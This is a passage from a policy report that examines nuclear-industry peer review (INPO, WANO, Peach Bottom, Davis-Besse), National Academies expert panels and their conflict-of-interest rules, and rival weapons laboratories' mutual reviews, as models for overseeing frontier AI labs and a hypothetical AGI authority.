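If a chief executive ignores all this, INPO can begin formal follow-up that may reach the company's board, lead to a change of leadership or even end in a shutdown, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The slides also recount that some members resisted INPO in its first five years, and that senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it.

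### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The best-known case of INPO going to a board concerns Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran. Rees emphasized it in his book. INPO's account is also public, because Austin (1988), one of the company's top executives, forwarded to the NRC a long letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had marked private and confidential and sent to a committee of the company's directors.

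INPO evaluated Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive that performance was declining and that supervisors did not enforce standards. A year later it evaluated the plant again and gave it a 5, the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", wrote again because the company's managers had been so defensive, and met him privately in April 1986. That autumn INPO saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were reportedly sleeping on shift.

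The reports came from six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired a few months earlier to make the operators more professional. They had first told the company's management, without result. INPO had correctly identified the lax supervision, but people who were there on every shift exposed the consequences.

After the shutdown the company asked INPO for a panel of industry advisers, then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. The plan largely blamed the operators. In August Pate told the directors' committee that head office was at fault and had not changed its approach. The chief operating officer replied that outside consultants had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the consultants' president told Pate the opposite and said he had made this clear to the company weeks before. In September INPO again rated the plant 5. When its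 team presented further criticisms in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted. The file was about seven inches thick. People the company had interviewed said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and had rubber band fights there.

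In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, but placed overall responsibility on head office. He noted that operators and the plant manager had lost their jobs, while nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies to all its directors, NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. The company assured the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". By September the company had a new chairman and chief executive.

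INPO told the chief executive privately for more than two years what was wrong, and he did not fix it. He left after the NRC had closed the plant, so his departure cannot be credited to INPO alone. INPO probably helped the directors see that replacing operators would not be enough, although the NRC had independently rejected the company's explanation in September 1987. The chronology comes from Pate, who wrote it to persuade the directors to act.

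The company was setting up several new groups to check on the plant, apparently because the NRC wanted more independent assessment. In his letter, Pate said that together these groups were excessive and would undermine the managers who were supposed to be in charge. A regulator might not have welcomed this advice. Pate may have been right, but his organisation, which the industry paid for, was arguing for fewer checks.

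### Should the reports be secret?

WANO defends secrecy by arguing that people admit weaknesses more readily when the admission will not appear in a newspaper or reach their regulator. Prozesky told World Nuclear News that WANO's reviewers can also be "far more aggressive and forthright" if their reports stay confidential. Wahlström and colleagues observed that the IAEA's reports on plants tend to be diplomatic because they often become public.

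The Peach Bottom case supports half of this argument. INPO told the company in confidence that it was an embarrassment to the nation, which no IAEA team has told a host in print. But confidentiality did not make the company open with INPO. The company fought to keep its investigation from INPO's reviewers, even though they had kept its secrets for years, presumably because it feared what they would conclude.

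Critics of secrecy object that the public cannot tell whether plants have fixed the problems reviewers found. Anyone can look up how many of the IAEA's recommendations the United Kingdom had carried out by 2024, but nobody outside the industry can do this for WANO's reviews. Prozesky answered in Nuclear Engineering International in 2016 that regulators ensure that plants meet minimum standards, while WANO looks for ways in which they fall short of excellence. That is reasonable where the regulator is good, but in Japan before 2011 the regulator had let some of its requirements slip.

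INPO's ratings don't always stay secret, though good news is much more likely to get out than bad. The electricians' union IBEW, for example, announced that a plant in Arkansas had improved to a 1 from what was reportedly a 3 two years earlier.

#### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Operators add the acid to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, and it had leaked through a cracked nozzle. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressure, and it was not designed to do so. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

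There had been many signs of the damage. Between November 1998 and May 1999 the plant's staff cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 17 times. Filters they used to replace monthly began to clog within a week or two, sometimes within a day, and in 1999 rust appeared in them. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC itself. Some third-party reviewers had noted the plant's long history of leaks but had not connected the signs.

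INPO evaluates US plants about every two years, so its teams presumably visited Davis-Besse while the lid was corroding. Outsiders cannot look up what the teams told the chief executive. They may have warned him and been ignored, or they may have missed the problem. Anyone thinking of copying INPO would want to know which, because an ignored warning would call for stronger pressure on chief executives, and a missed problem would call for different reviewers.

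Public reporting did not protect the plant either. In 1999 NRC inspectors discussed the leakage in five consecutive reports, but nobody found its source. Open records were more useful afterwards, when they helped investigators establish who had known what.

The more fundamental problem was a shared blind spot, an error that everyone in a group misses because they have the same training, data or assumptions. In 1993 groups of reactor owners told the NRC that routine inspections would catch any leak before the acid did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. Tests indicated that even acid from leaks too small for the plants' instruments to measure could eat through about four inches of steel a year. Some NRC staff knew about these results, but most did not. A visiting engineer from a similar plant would probably have shared the owners' assumption, and no rule about publication would have changed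 that.

#### WANO after Fukushima

By February 2010 WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world, so unlike the IAEA's plant reviewers, it had been to Fukushima Daiichi before the accident. But its teams studied how people ran a plant and did not review its design basis, meaning the events, such as a tsunami of a given height, that engineers had built it to withstand. A commission WANO set up after the accident identified this omission as a possible gap.

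WANO's reviewers now examine emergency preparedness and how an operator manages the design basis, but they still do not recommend changes to the design itself. When Nuclear Engineering International asked whether the new reviews would have caught the problems at Fukushima, Prozesky said WANO would have "a better chance", which was probably a fair claim.

After a long debate, WANO's governors also decided to keep the reports secret, though they agreed to be open about how WANO works. Publishing the old reports might have shown seismologists and local governments that no reviewer had examined the tsunami risk, although it would not have revealed the risk itself. WANO could partly meet the objection to secrecy, with little loss of candour, by publishing what its reviewers examined at each plant and how many of their findings remain open.

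### Have the plants improved?

American reactors run much better than they did in 1979. Ellis sums up part of the change as "63/92", which presumably means that the typical plant could once produce 63% of its maximum output and can now produce 92%. His chart for 2007 to 2014 shows a median of about 91% every year. These figures measure reliability, which overlaps with safety but is not the same thing, as when Davis-Besse was generating electricity while acid ate through its reactor lid.

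INPO also counts "consequential events", which it regards as precursors to more serious ones, and in 2020 it set out to halve them within ten years. Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. The count is a better indicator of safety, but INPO decides what qualifies as an event and relies on its members to report them.

INPO's contribution to the improvement is hard to measure. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its own rules. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made every idle day expensive for a plant's owner, and large, experienced reactor operators bought plants from smaller utilities. Some poor performers closed, which raised the average. All US nuclear utilities belong to INPO, so there is no comparison group. A researcher could learn more by checking whether plants that narrowly received a bad rating improved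 faster than plants that narrowly avoided one, but the ratings are confidential.

### Could frontier labs do the same?

Other industries have considered copying INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil and gas companies set up a private body to enforce standards of excellence. While the commission was still working, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. Ellis doubts that INPO can be replicated elsewhere. US utilities had been through one accident that transformed their industry, mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect.

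Some of this is changing even in the nuclear industry. Companies developing new kinds of reactor want to protect their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with them. It has had little contact with several makers of very small reactors.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are few enough that their chief executives could meet around one table. Some labs are in rival countries, but that need not rule out an association. WANO has American, Russian and Chinese members, and it kept both its Russian and Ukrainian operators after Russia invaded Ukraine, although several utilities moved from its Moscow centre to the one in Paris.

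It is more doubtful that AI companies share a reputation. A nuclear accident turns voters against reactors in general, as Engkvist's employer found out in Germany, whereas a scandal at one AI company may send its customers to a competitor. If governments responded to a disaster by halting the training of powerful models everywhere, the labs would be hostages of each other too. But they would have to believe this before the disaster, and US utilities founded INPO only after their accident.

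The AI labs' work is similar enough that an engineer from one could understand what another was doing, and some labs have already tested each other's models. But reviewers would need to see how a company trains its models, which is what it most wants to hide from competitors. A nuclear utility, by contrast, gave away very little by letting a visitor from another state watch its operators.

Finally, INPO had the backing of the NRC, which stationed inspectors at every plant and could close one. Peach Bottom suggests that private ratings would have achieved far less without the NRC. An AGI authority that could halt a dangerous model might likewise make peer review among the labs more effective. Peer review of the authority itself would be harder. It would have no fellow members whose business its mistakes could ruin, no insurer to raise its premiums and perhaps no board for a reviewer to write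 to. Its closest peers would be similar authorities abroad, if there were any, and their governments might well regard it as a rival.

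## How National Academies panels work and who sits on them

An AGI authority with no peers at home could still answer to scientists outside government. The United States usually arranges this through an expert panel, a committee of specialists who assess a question and report on it, typically at the request of a public body. The best-known panels belong to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private non-profit organisation that grew out of an academy Congress chartered in 1863. About 6,000 experts a year work on its projects without pay. The Academies' most formal product is the consensus study, in which a committee agrees on findings and recommendations.

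### From the question to the report

Most studies begin when a federal agency wants advice, or when a member of Congress wants an agency to seek it. *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006), written for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a health advocacy group, describes the politics behind many of these requests. An industry that opposes a coming regulation may ask a friendly legislator to fund a review of the science behind it, and campaigners may lobby for a study that will support a stricter rule. Sometimes two agencies want an arbiter. One panel examined perchlorate, a component of rocket fuel, because the Defense Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed about how much pollution should require a clean-up.

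The Academies' staff and the sponsor then agree on a "statement of task", which lists the questions the panel will answer. A committee of the Academies' governing board must approve the statement and occasionally turns down a study that it thinks the sponsor has framed badly, according to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*.

Staff collect suggestions for members and propose a list, which the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves provisionally. The public then has 20 calendar days to comment on the names, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Members fill in disclosure forms and, at their first meeting, discuss one another's conflicts of interest and the panel's balance. Objections can change who sits on a panel. One on genetically engineered crops, which started work in late 2014, gained three members after public comments and two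 resignations.

The panel hears outside witnesses in public, and anyone can request the documents that outsiders give it. It deliberates in closed meetings and publishes only brief summaries of them. A member who disagrees may write a dissent.

The draft goes to outside experts, whose names the Academies withhold from the panel until they publish the report. These reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the findings and whether the panel has answered the questions it was given, not whether they agree with it. The panel must respond to their comments but does not have to accept them, and one or two independent monitors decide whether its responses are good enough. The Academies "review things all but to death," Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who had reviewed the crops report, told The Chronicle of Higher Education in 2017.

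### What the sponsor may not do

Once the sponsor has agreed to the task and the budget, it has no control over the study. It can suggest committee members but not choose them. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) ordinarily barred the sponsor's employees from serving. The sponsor receives the report only after the review is over and has no chance to suggest changes. The host of an IAEA mission, by contrast, corrects the draft and decides whether to publish it.

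But the sponsor keeps considerable power over what a panel studies. Reviewers check that the panel has not gone beyond its statement of task, and the National Academies now require every sponsor's agreement before making substantive changes to a project. Suppose an AGI authority commissioned a study of its computer security, and the panel came to suspect that the authority's leaders were using its models against their political opponents. The panel could not investigate this without the authority's consent. It would be safer for the legislature to write the question and pay for the study.

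### Section 15 and the word "unavoidable"

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 set rules on openness and balance for the many committees that advise the US government, but Congress left the Academies out. Animal rights groups later sued for access to one panel's deliberations, and in January 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act covered the Academies. The Academies protested that officials and lobbyists would gain influence over their studies, and that December Congress gave them separate rules in section 15 of the Act.

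The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, regulates panels indirectly, by forbidding federal agencies to use a panel's advice if an agency managed or controlled the panel or if the Academies did not follow certain procedures. Under these procedures, the Academies must make their "best efforts" to keep anyone with a relevant conflict of interest off a panel, unless they promptly disclose the conflict to the public and determine that it is unavoidable. They must also make the panel "fairly balanced", again in their own judgement. Section 15 neither gives panels the power to demand documents from an agency nor requires the agency to reply to their findings.

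Congress did not define a conflict of interest or say when one is unavoidable, so the Academies decide both. Their 2003 policy defined a conflict as a current interest, ordinarily financial, that could impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. It treated strong opinions as bias, which the Academies usually try to balance with opposing opinions.

The National Academies used the exception for three members with conflicts of interest on the panel for *Making Medicines Affordable* (2018), a report on drug prices. One was chief medical officer of Flagship Pioneering and owned shares in the drug maker Merck, another had run the biotechnology company Genzyme, and the third had been a senior executive at the insurer UnitedHealth. The Academies explained that the panel needed each man's expertise and that they could not find anyone available with equivalent experience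 and no conflict.

This is a reasonable test, but it compares each candidate only with people who have the same experience. If a panel needs someone who has run a drug company, every good candidate will have ties to the industry. Unavoidable conflicts are rare across the Academies. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that in 2016 they used some 5,500 experts on panels and judged that 14 had a relevant conflict. But a press report from the same year, which the campaign group GMWatch reposted as *US National Academy of Sciences biotech panel faces conflict of interest questions*, counted two conflicts among the 13 members of one biotechnology panel.

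Avoiding conflicts of interest would be even harder in AI. Suppose the Academies needed people who could judge whether an AGI authority was able to contain a powerful model during training. Most people who have done such work at the largest scale did it at a frontier lab, and many own shares in one. Section 15 doesn't limit the number of exceptions, so the Academies could honestly find each conflict unavoidable and end up with a panel made up mostly of members who needed exceptions. A researcher who had left a lab and sold her shares would not need one, even if she hoped to go back.

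A panel could hear conflicted experts as witnesses without making them members. Under the Academies' 2003 policy, a scientist could not sit on a panel whose central purpose was to evaluate his own work, but he could give it information. An AI panel could draw its members from fields such as computer security, statistics and nuclear safety, and question people from the labs in public. But its members might not notice when a witness left something out.

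### How many members have ties?

Goozner and Maudlin examined 21 panels and found that 56 of the 320 members, or 18%, had financial ties within the previous five years to companies or industries with a stake in their panel's subject. The Academies had told the public about fewer than half of these ties. Goozner and Maudlin also classed 66 members as leaning towards industry, because of their jobs, writings, court testimony or long financial relationships, and only nine as close to environmental or public interest groups.

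Ten of the 11 members of a panel that evaluated a government programme to capture and store carbon dioxide had ties to industries that emit it. David Bellinger of Harvard joined a panel on the benefits and risks of eating seafood after working on a study, partly funded by the fishing industry, of much the same question. The Academies' staff saw no conflict, because he and his colleagues had finished the study and submitted it to a journal before the panel was formed. The perchlorate panel lost a member, Richard Bull, after a group representing users of the chemical publicised a report he had co-written for the Defense Department's contractors. The Academies had previously said that his work for the industry was over. They relied on members to disclose their ties and did no background checks.

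CSPI did not choose the 21 panels at random. Most dealt with health or environmental regulation, where ties to industry are probably more common than in a field like astronomy. But Goozner and Maudlin could not see the confidential disclosure forms, so they probably missed some ties. Goozner acknowledged to Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, that they had found no evidence that industry ties had altered any panel's conclusions, but he wondered whether panels with such ties were less bold than they would otherwise have been.

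That is hard to check, because the Academies keep drafts and reviewers' comments confidential even after publication. If a panel weakened a recommendation to satisfy a member with shares in an affected company, outsiders would see only the weaker version. Richard Shiffrin, a psychologist who helped lead a meeting at the Academies in 2017, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that scientists' most common complaint about the reports is that they are too careful. Ties to industry could be one cause, but so could the need for a dozen or more people to agree.

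#### Genetically engineered crops

*Conflicts of interest among committee members* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) examined the panel behind the Academies' May 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, which was largely favourable to the crops. The panel's 20 members said they had found no conflicts of interest among themselves. Krimsky and Schwab searched journal articles, CVs, news stories and the US patent database for ties from about three years before the study onwards, and counted financial interests of any size. They found that six members had at least one such interest: five had received research funding from companies, and five held patents or patent applications. All of these interests favoured genetic engineering.

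The Academies themselves had received between $1 million and $5 million from each of Monsanto, DuPont and Dow, which all sold engineered seeds. The Academies named the crops study's sponsors in the report but did not mention these gifts. A Monsanto employee also sat on the board that helped oversee the study.

Some of the six conflicts look weaker than others. Several of the patents belonged to universities or research foundations, and Krimsky and Schwab did not show how much money, if any, the inventors stood to make. One member's only listed tie was support from the Scotts Company, which she had acknowledged in a 2012 article, two years before the panel met. Krimsky and Schwab also disclosed commitments of their own in their article. Schwab worked for the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, and Krimsky was an unpaid board member of the Council for Responsible Genetics. Even so, five of the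 six panel members apparently held their interests while they served, and the Academies' own policy covered current interests.

#### Painkillers and wasted drugs

In 2011 a panel at the Institute of Medicine, then part of the Academies, argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising in the United States. Symons recounts in *National Academies respond to conflict of interest claims* that three years later the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel and MedPage Today reported that nine of the panel's 19 members had current or recent connections to makers of narcotic painkillers.

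The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, found a similar pattern in an Academies report from February 2021. Congress had asked whether drug companies were overcharging by selling intravenous drugs in vials so large that hospitals threw some of the contents away. The panel advised Congress not to make the companies pay for the waste. Two of its 14 members had conflicts of interest that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable. POGO found that at least seven others had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One of them was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck while he served on the panel.

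| Who counted | Whom they counted | What they counted | Members with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | About 5,500 panel experts, 2016 | Conflicts under the Academies' own policy | 14 (0.3%) |
| Goozner and Maudlin | 21 panels, to 2006 | Relevant financial ties within five years | 56 of 320 (18%) |
| Krimsky and Schwab | Engineered crops panel, 2016 | Relevant interests of any size within about three years | 6 of 20 (30%) |
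| Two news organisations | Pain panel, 2011 | Current or recent connections to painkiller makers | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| POGO | Wasted drugs panel, 2021 | Current or past ties to drug companies, plus the two disclosed conflicts | At least 9 of 14 (64%) |

The percentages differ so much partly because they are based on different definitions, and partly because critics investigate panels they already suspect. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of all panel members who have ties. Applying one definition to a random sample of panels would give a much better estimate. To find out whether ties change conclusions, the Academies could give the same question and evidence to two panels, only one of which included people with ties. This would be expensive but might be worth doing once for an important subject.

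Checking for financial ties also misses people whose careers depend on the answer. In *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, describes a panel on whether US-funded researchers still need to experiment on primates. Ten of the 13 members had used animals in their research. The Academies flagged possible conflicts for two members involved with companies that make alternatives to animal testing, but for none of those who experimented on primates for a living. This happened because the Academies' policy focuses on financial interests, and the same policy could miss a blind spot that panelists share. An AI panel might consist entirely of professors who own no shares but have spent their careers on the kind of system they are judging.

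### The Academies' replies and the new rules

The Academies rejected CSPI's definition of a conflict. Their spokesman, William Kearney, told Schmidt that the definition would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts, and that it excluded people with no financial stake in a study's outcome. Dan Greenbaum, who headed a research institute on air pollution and served on one of the Academies' boards, agreed that the definition could shut out some outstanding and impartial scientists. But he thought CSPI's scrutiny had been useful because it pushed the Academies to collect information about conflicts earlier.

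The National Academies (2017) were angrier this time. They called it "unfair and disingenuous" of Krimsky and Schwab to substitute their own idea of a conflict for the Academies' policy, and insisted that every member had complied with that policy. They pointed out that the panel had reviewed about 1,000 publications and posted the funding sources of hundreds of them online. This was a fair defence of the panel's thoroughness, but it did not address the patents and research money that Krimsky and Schwab had found.

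The following month the National Academies began to change their rules. They agreed to name members with conflicts of interest in their reports and in the drafts that reviewers see, rather than only on their website. They also made their staff follow the same disclosure rules as panel members. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that they were considering whether to count past ties and change the financial threshold. Kearney denied that the criticism had prompted the review, though the timing makes this hard to believe.

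A new policy followed in September 2021. On a January 2025 version of the National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, members must list relevant ties from the past five years and any public positions they have taken on the panel's subject. The Academies publish this information when they announce the panel and again in its report. This is close to the five-year disclosure period CSPI wanted, but past ties still do not disqualify anyone. Krimsky and Schwab had wanted the Academies to drop their $10,000 threshold for investments, but the Academies raised it to $15,000.

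The form also exempts research funding that a company awards on merit and without restrictions on the work or its publication. A computer scientist whose research depended on grants from a frontier lab might therefore have nothing to declare. POGO argued in December 2021 that the Academies should end this exemption and disqualify anyone with a relevant tie in the past ten years, unless the Academies could publicly justify an exception. In AI, a ten-year rule would exclude a large share of the people who have built modern language models. The Academies would then have to make many more exceptions, and panel membership would depend even more on which conflicts they considered unavoidable.

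A founding law for an AGI authority could limit this discretion by capping the share of conflicted members on any panel, for instance at a quarter, and letting someone other than the appointing body approve each exception. The panel might then lack some expertise, and it would have to state in its report which questions it could not answer.

### The spent fuel dispute

Section 15 also requires the Academies to publish a panel's final report unless they determine that it contains material exempt from US freedom of information law, such as classified information or trade secrets. In that case they must publish a shortened version. In 2004 and 2005 the Academies argued with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over what such a version could contain.

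After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some scientists warned that terrorists might drain the pools where power companies keep used reactor fuel, and that the fuel could then catch fire. Congress asked the Academies to investigate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulated the pools and considered them safe, helped pay for the study. In July 2004 the panel delivered a classified report, concluding that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that in some cases a fire could release large amounts of radioactive material. The panel recommended fairly cheap precautions, such as spreading the hottest fuel around the pool and installing water sprays.

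The Academies and the NRC then argued for months about the public version. The NRC maintained that the text could help terrorists, while the Academies thought they could safely publish more. In March 2005, the NRC sent Congress an unclassified response that disputed some of the panel's conclusions. The public could read this response before the report itself, because the Academies did not publish their version until April.

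The NRC had reason to be cautious, since nobody should publish instructions for draining a fuel pool. But it was also the agency under criticism, so it had an interest in avoiding embarrassment as well as in protecting security. Section 15 lets the Academies decide whether a report contains exempt material, but the executive branch controls what is classified, so the Academies could not overrule the NRC on their own.

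An AGI authority would be in the same position. The Academies have done secret work before, including reviews of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so they could probably find people with security clearances. Publishing their findings would be harder. Much of the evidence would be classified or include trade secrets from frontier labs, and the authority would know better than anyone which details were dangerous. A judge or a legislative committee with security clearance could rule, by a fixed deadline, on disputes over what to publish.

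### Money, politics and AI

The Academies' independence also depends on who pays them. In 2004 their budget was $218 million, and government agencies provided more than 80% of it, according to Goozner and Maudlin. Federal agencies have remained their main source of money. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled dozens of their contracts, and the Academies laid off staff.

That year the Academies also came into conflict with the administration's allies over the EPA's proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Nobody in government had asked the Academies for a study, so they paid for one themselves, and in September their panel concluded that the evidence for the finding had grown stronger. The Republican chairman of the House oversight committee opened an investigation into the study.

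The Academies can still contradict the government when they have their own money, but most of their work needs a sponsor. In their current statement of principles, they promise not to remove or revise past reports, apart from minor corrections soon after publication, and not to sign agreements that would compromise their standards. They also expect their federal work to "evolve to reflect changing federal priorities". An administration that did not want anyone to examine its AGI authority could decline to commission a panel rather than censor one. The Academies could look for private money instead, but in this field much of it would come from technology companies, and critics would object as they did to the gifts from Monsanto, DuPont and Dow.

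The Academies published a study of AI's effects on jobs in November 2024 and one of its uses and dangers in biology in March 2025. Neither panel set out to judge how a frontier lab trains its models or keeps them under control. A panel that did would have to work faster than usual. The engineered crops study took about a year and a half, and a frontier lab may replace its best model several times in that period.

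## Rival laboratories as each other's reviewers

The Academies can usually find experts outside an agency who understand its work. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because almost every American who knows how to design a warhead learned it at Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear explosives in US weapons. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the other parts, such as the electronics that arm and fire the weapons. All three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, and their weapons work is secret. The United States copes with the shortage of outside experts by keeping Los Alamos and Livermore separate and having each check the other's weapons.

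### Why review mattered more after 1992

During the Cold War the two laboratories competed to design new warheads. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that reviews were rarer and less formal then, mainly because the government could find out whether a design worked by exploding it.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Since then, designers have relied on computer simulations, data from old tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Every simulation leaves out some of what happens inside a warhead, and the people who wrote it may not notice what is missing.

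In 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a treaty banning all explosive nuclear tests. He reserved the right to leave the treaty if the government lost confidence in a weapon it considered critical, and he ordered a yearly report on the stockpile to inform that decision. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how Los Alamos contributes to the report. Each laboratory's director must say whether any problem with a weapon requires an explosive test. A director who has doubts could start a debate about ending the moratorium, but if a director is wrongly confident, the country could be left with a warhead that does not work.

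### How Los Alamos and Livermore check each other

In 2008 the directors of the two design laboratories and the NNSA set up the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which Congress later authorised and funded. Los Alamos is responsible for one type of bomb and three types of missile warhead, and Livermore has a team to assess each of them. Los Alamos does the same for Livermore's weapons.

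The director responsible for a weapon chooses which questions about its safety, reliability and effectiveness the other laboratory should examine. The visiting team then makes its own model of the weapon, runs its own computer codes and compares the simulated performance with the military's requirements. The two laboratories' codes differ in their programming and their physics, including the equations of state that describe how plutonium responds to pressure and heat. The laboratories have more reason to trust the codes if both sets give similar results, and the two teams try to explain any disagreement.

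Under the calendar Shalles describes, Livermore's teams give their preliminary results to Los Alamos's technical staff in April and to a deputy director in July, then brief the director in August. He considers their findings alongside his own designers' response and signs his annual letter by the end of September. Livermore's written reports don't arrive until December, so he has to rely on the briefings and preliminary reports.

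Since 2003 the law has also required each laboratory to use a red team, a group that challenges the laboratory's conclusions. The red team must include experts from both of the other laboratories. At Los Alamos, it starts work in February, reads drafts, interviews staff and reports to the director in August.

The statute requires red teams, but it lets the head of the NNSA decide whether to set up the teams that make independent calculations. If he does, those teams must have access to all data from routine inspections of the stockpile and from past explosive tests. Under the current text, in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, each director must summarise the reviewers' findings in a report to the secretary of energy and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the energy and defence departments. The secretaries must send these reports, unchanged,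 to the president by 1 February, and he has until 15 March to forward them to Congress. If he misses the deadline, the directors must brief the congressional defence committees by the end of March.

This last rule would suit an AGI authority, because it stops a president from suppressing a report by holding on to it. But the reviewers report to the director of the laboratory they are reviewing, and he writes the summary that Congress sees, so he can tone down their criticism even though the secretaries cannot tone down his report. Attaching the reviewers' full reports would easily fix this. The head of US Strategic Command provides a partial check by writing a separate assessment with advice from retired weapons experts. All the reports that reach Congress are classified.

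There is a case for letting reviewers report privately to the director. The National Academies argued that the two teams are more likely to have constructive discussions when no funding depends on the result. An earlier competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead went much worse. Each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting, in front of defence and NNSA officials who would help decide between them. The criticism improved both designs but caused resentment between the laboratories and distrust of the NNSA, which remained in 2015. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone built a prototype.

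### What the Academies found in 2015

The laboratories told the Academies' panel that they took part in about 800 reviews of weapons and weapons science a year, roughly half of them entirely internal. These figures are estimates because the laboratories counted in different ways. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about a quarter of the reviews involved someone from outside the weapons complex, such as an academic or a military customer.

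The panel judged peer review at all three laboratories to be broadly "healthy and robust". Some of its best examples involved people who were not weapons designers. At Sandia, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error that several in-house reviews had missed. The error was in a safety feature of a system that arms and fires a weapon. Los Alamos and Livermore had long disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered, until someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had never worked on weapons suggested a method that both adopted. So more people may be able to review the work usefully than could do it themselves, provided they can get security clearances.

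Reviewers can also be right without changing anything. In some cases the Air Force or Navy did not make the changes reviewers recommended, perhaps because of cost. In another case, the review was not rigorous enough to persuade the production team to spend money on a better fix.

The panel found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course. It also looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear examples. It suggested that the laboratories' designers usually get things right, and that they often catch their own mistakes while preparing for a review. Both explanations are plausible, but the second is hard to confirm because nobody counts the errors that designers correct before the reviewers arrive. The lack of known failures is weak evidence that the reviews work, because the laboratories supplied most of the examples and, without explosive tests, a flaw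 that both of them missed might never be found.

The panel was more worried about the future. Staff and managers were moving between the laboratories, and the Department of Energy was encouraging Los Alamos and Livermore to share codes and analysis methods. Sharing can save money and spread good ideas, but a team that uses the same code as the designers will probably repeat any mistake in it. The panel recommended that the two laboratories keep separate design teams with different methods, even at some extra cost. It also warned that in about a decade neither laboratory would have anyone left with hands-on experience of designing or testing weapons. Reviewers at both laboratories will then have learned from the same archive of old tests.

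### What rivals cannot catch

The law on annual assessments has changed little since 2015. Congress moved it to a different part of the US Code in 2025 but kept the red teams compulsory and the independent calculations optional. Another provision calls for ways to ensure that each laboratory has "full and complete access to all weapons data" for peer review, according to PolicyRisk.

But public scrutiny of the weapons programme has shrunk. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Feds Give Los Alamos Lab "Very Good" in Accelerating Nuclear Arms Race* (2026), a press release from a group opposed to nuclear weapons, describes cuts to the environmental reviews in which citizens can comment on federal plans. The NNSA decided to skip the draft environmental statements and public hearings for Sandia and for the expansion of a plutonium facility at Livermore. The Department of Energy completed a special assessment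 of the troubled programme to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, in December 2025 but had not published it by March 2026. One full public review, of pit production, was still due because campaigners had won it in a legal settlement.

These environmental reviews let citizens ask why the country wants a warhead. The laboratories' reviewers do not address that question, although peer review is still necessary because a citizen at a hearing cannot check a warhead simulation. The Defense Department sets the requirements and the reviewers judge whether a weapon meets them, so Livermore can find that a Los Alamos warhead might fail, but not that the United States would be better off without it. Both laboratories also stand to gain from new weapons work, so neither has much reason to ask whether a weapon is needed.

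The Academies' panel had a similar limitation. To preserve design skills, it recommended that the laboratories regularly compete to design and build a prototype weapon, which would never enter the stockpile. It recognised that critics might accuse it of fuelling an arms race, and replied that Congress had already authorised similar work. That was a reasonable answer from a panel that the government had asked about peer review and design competition, but it left others to address the objection.

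### Cleared outsiders

Technical findings can still help outsiders challenge a policy. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, for example, argues that the United States does not need new plutonium pits for its existing weapons. It cites independent experts who concluded in 2006 that pits last at least 100 years, and the present ones are about 43 years old on average. Only people with access to secret data could estimate how long pits last, and their estimate carries more weight if they don't work for the laboratories that would make the new ones.

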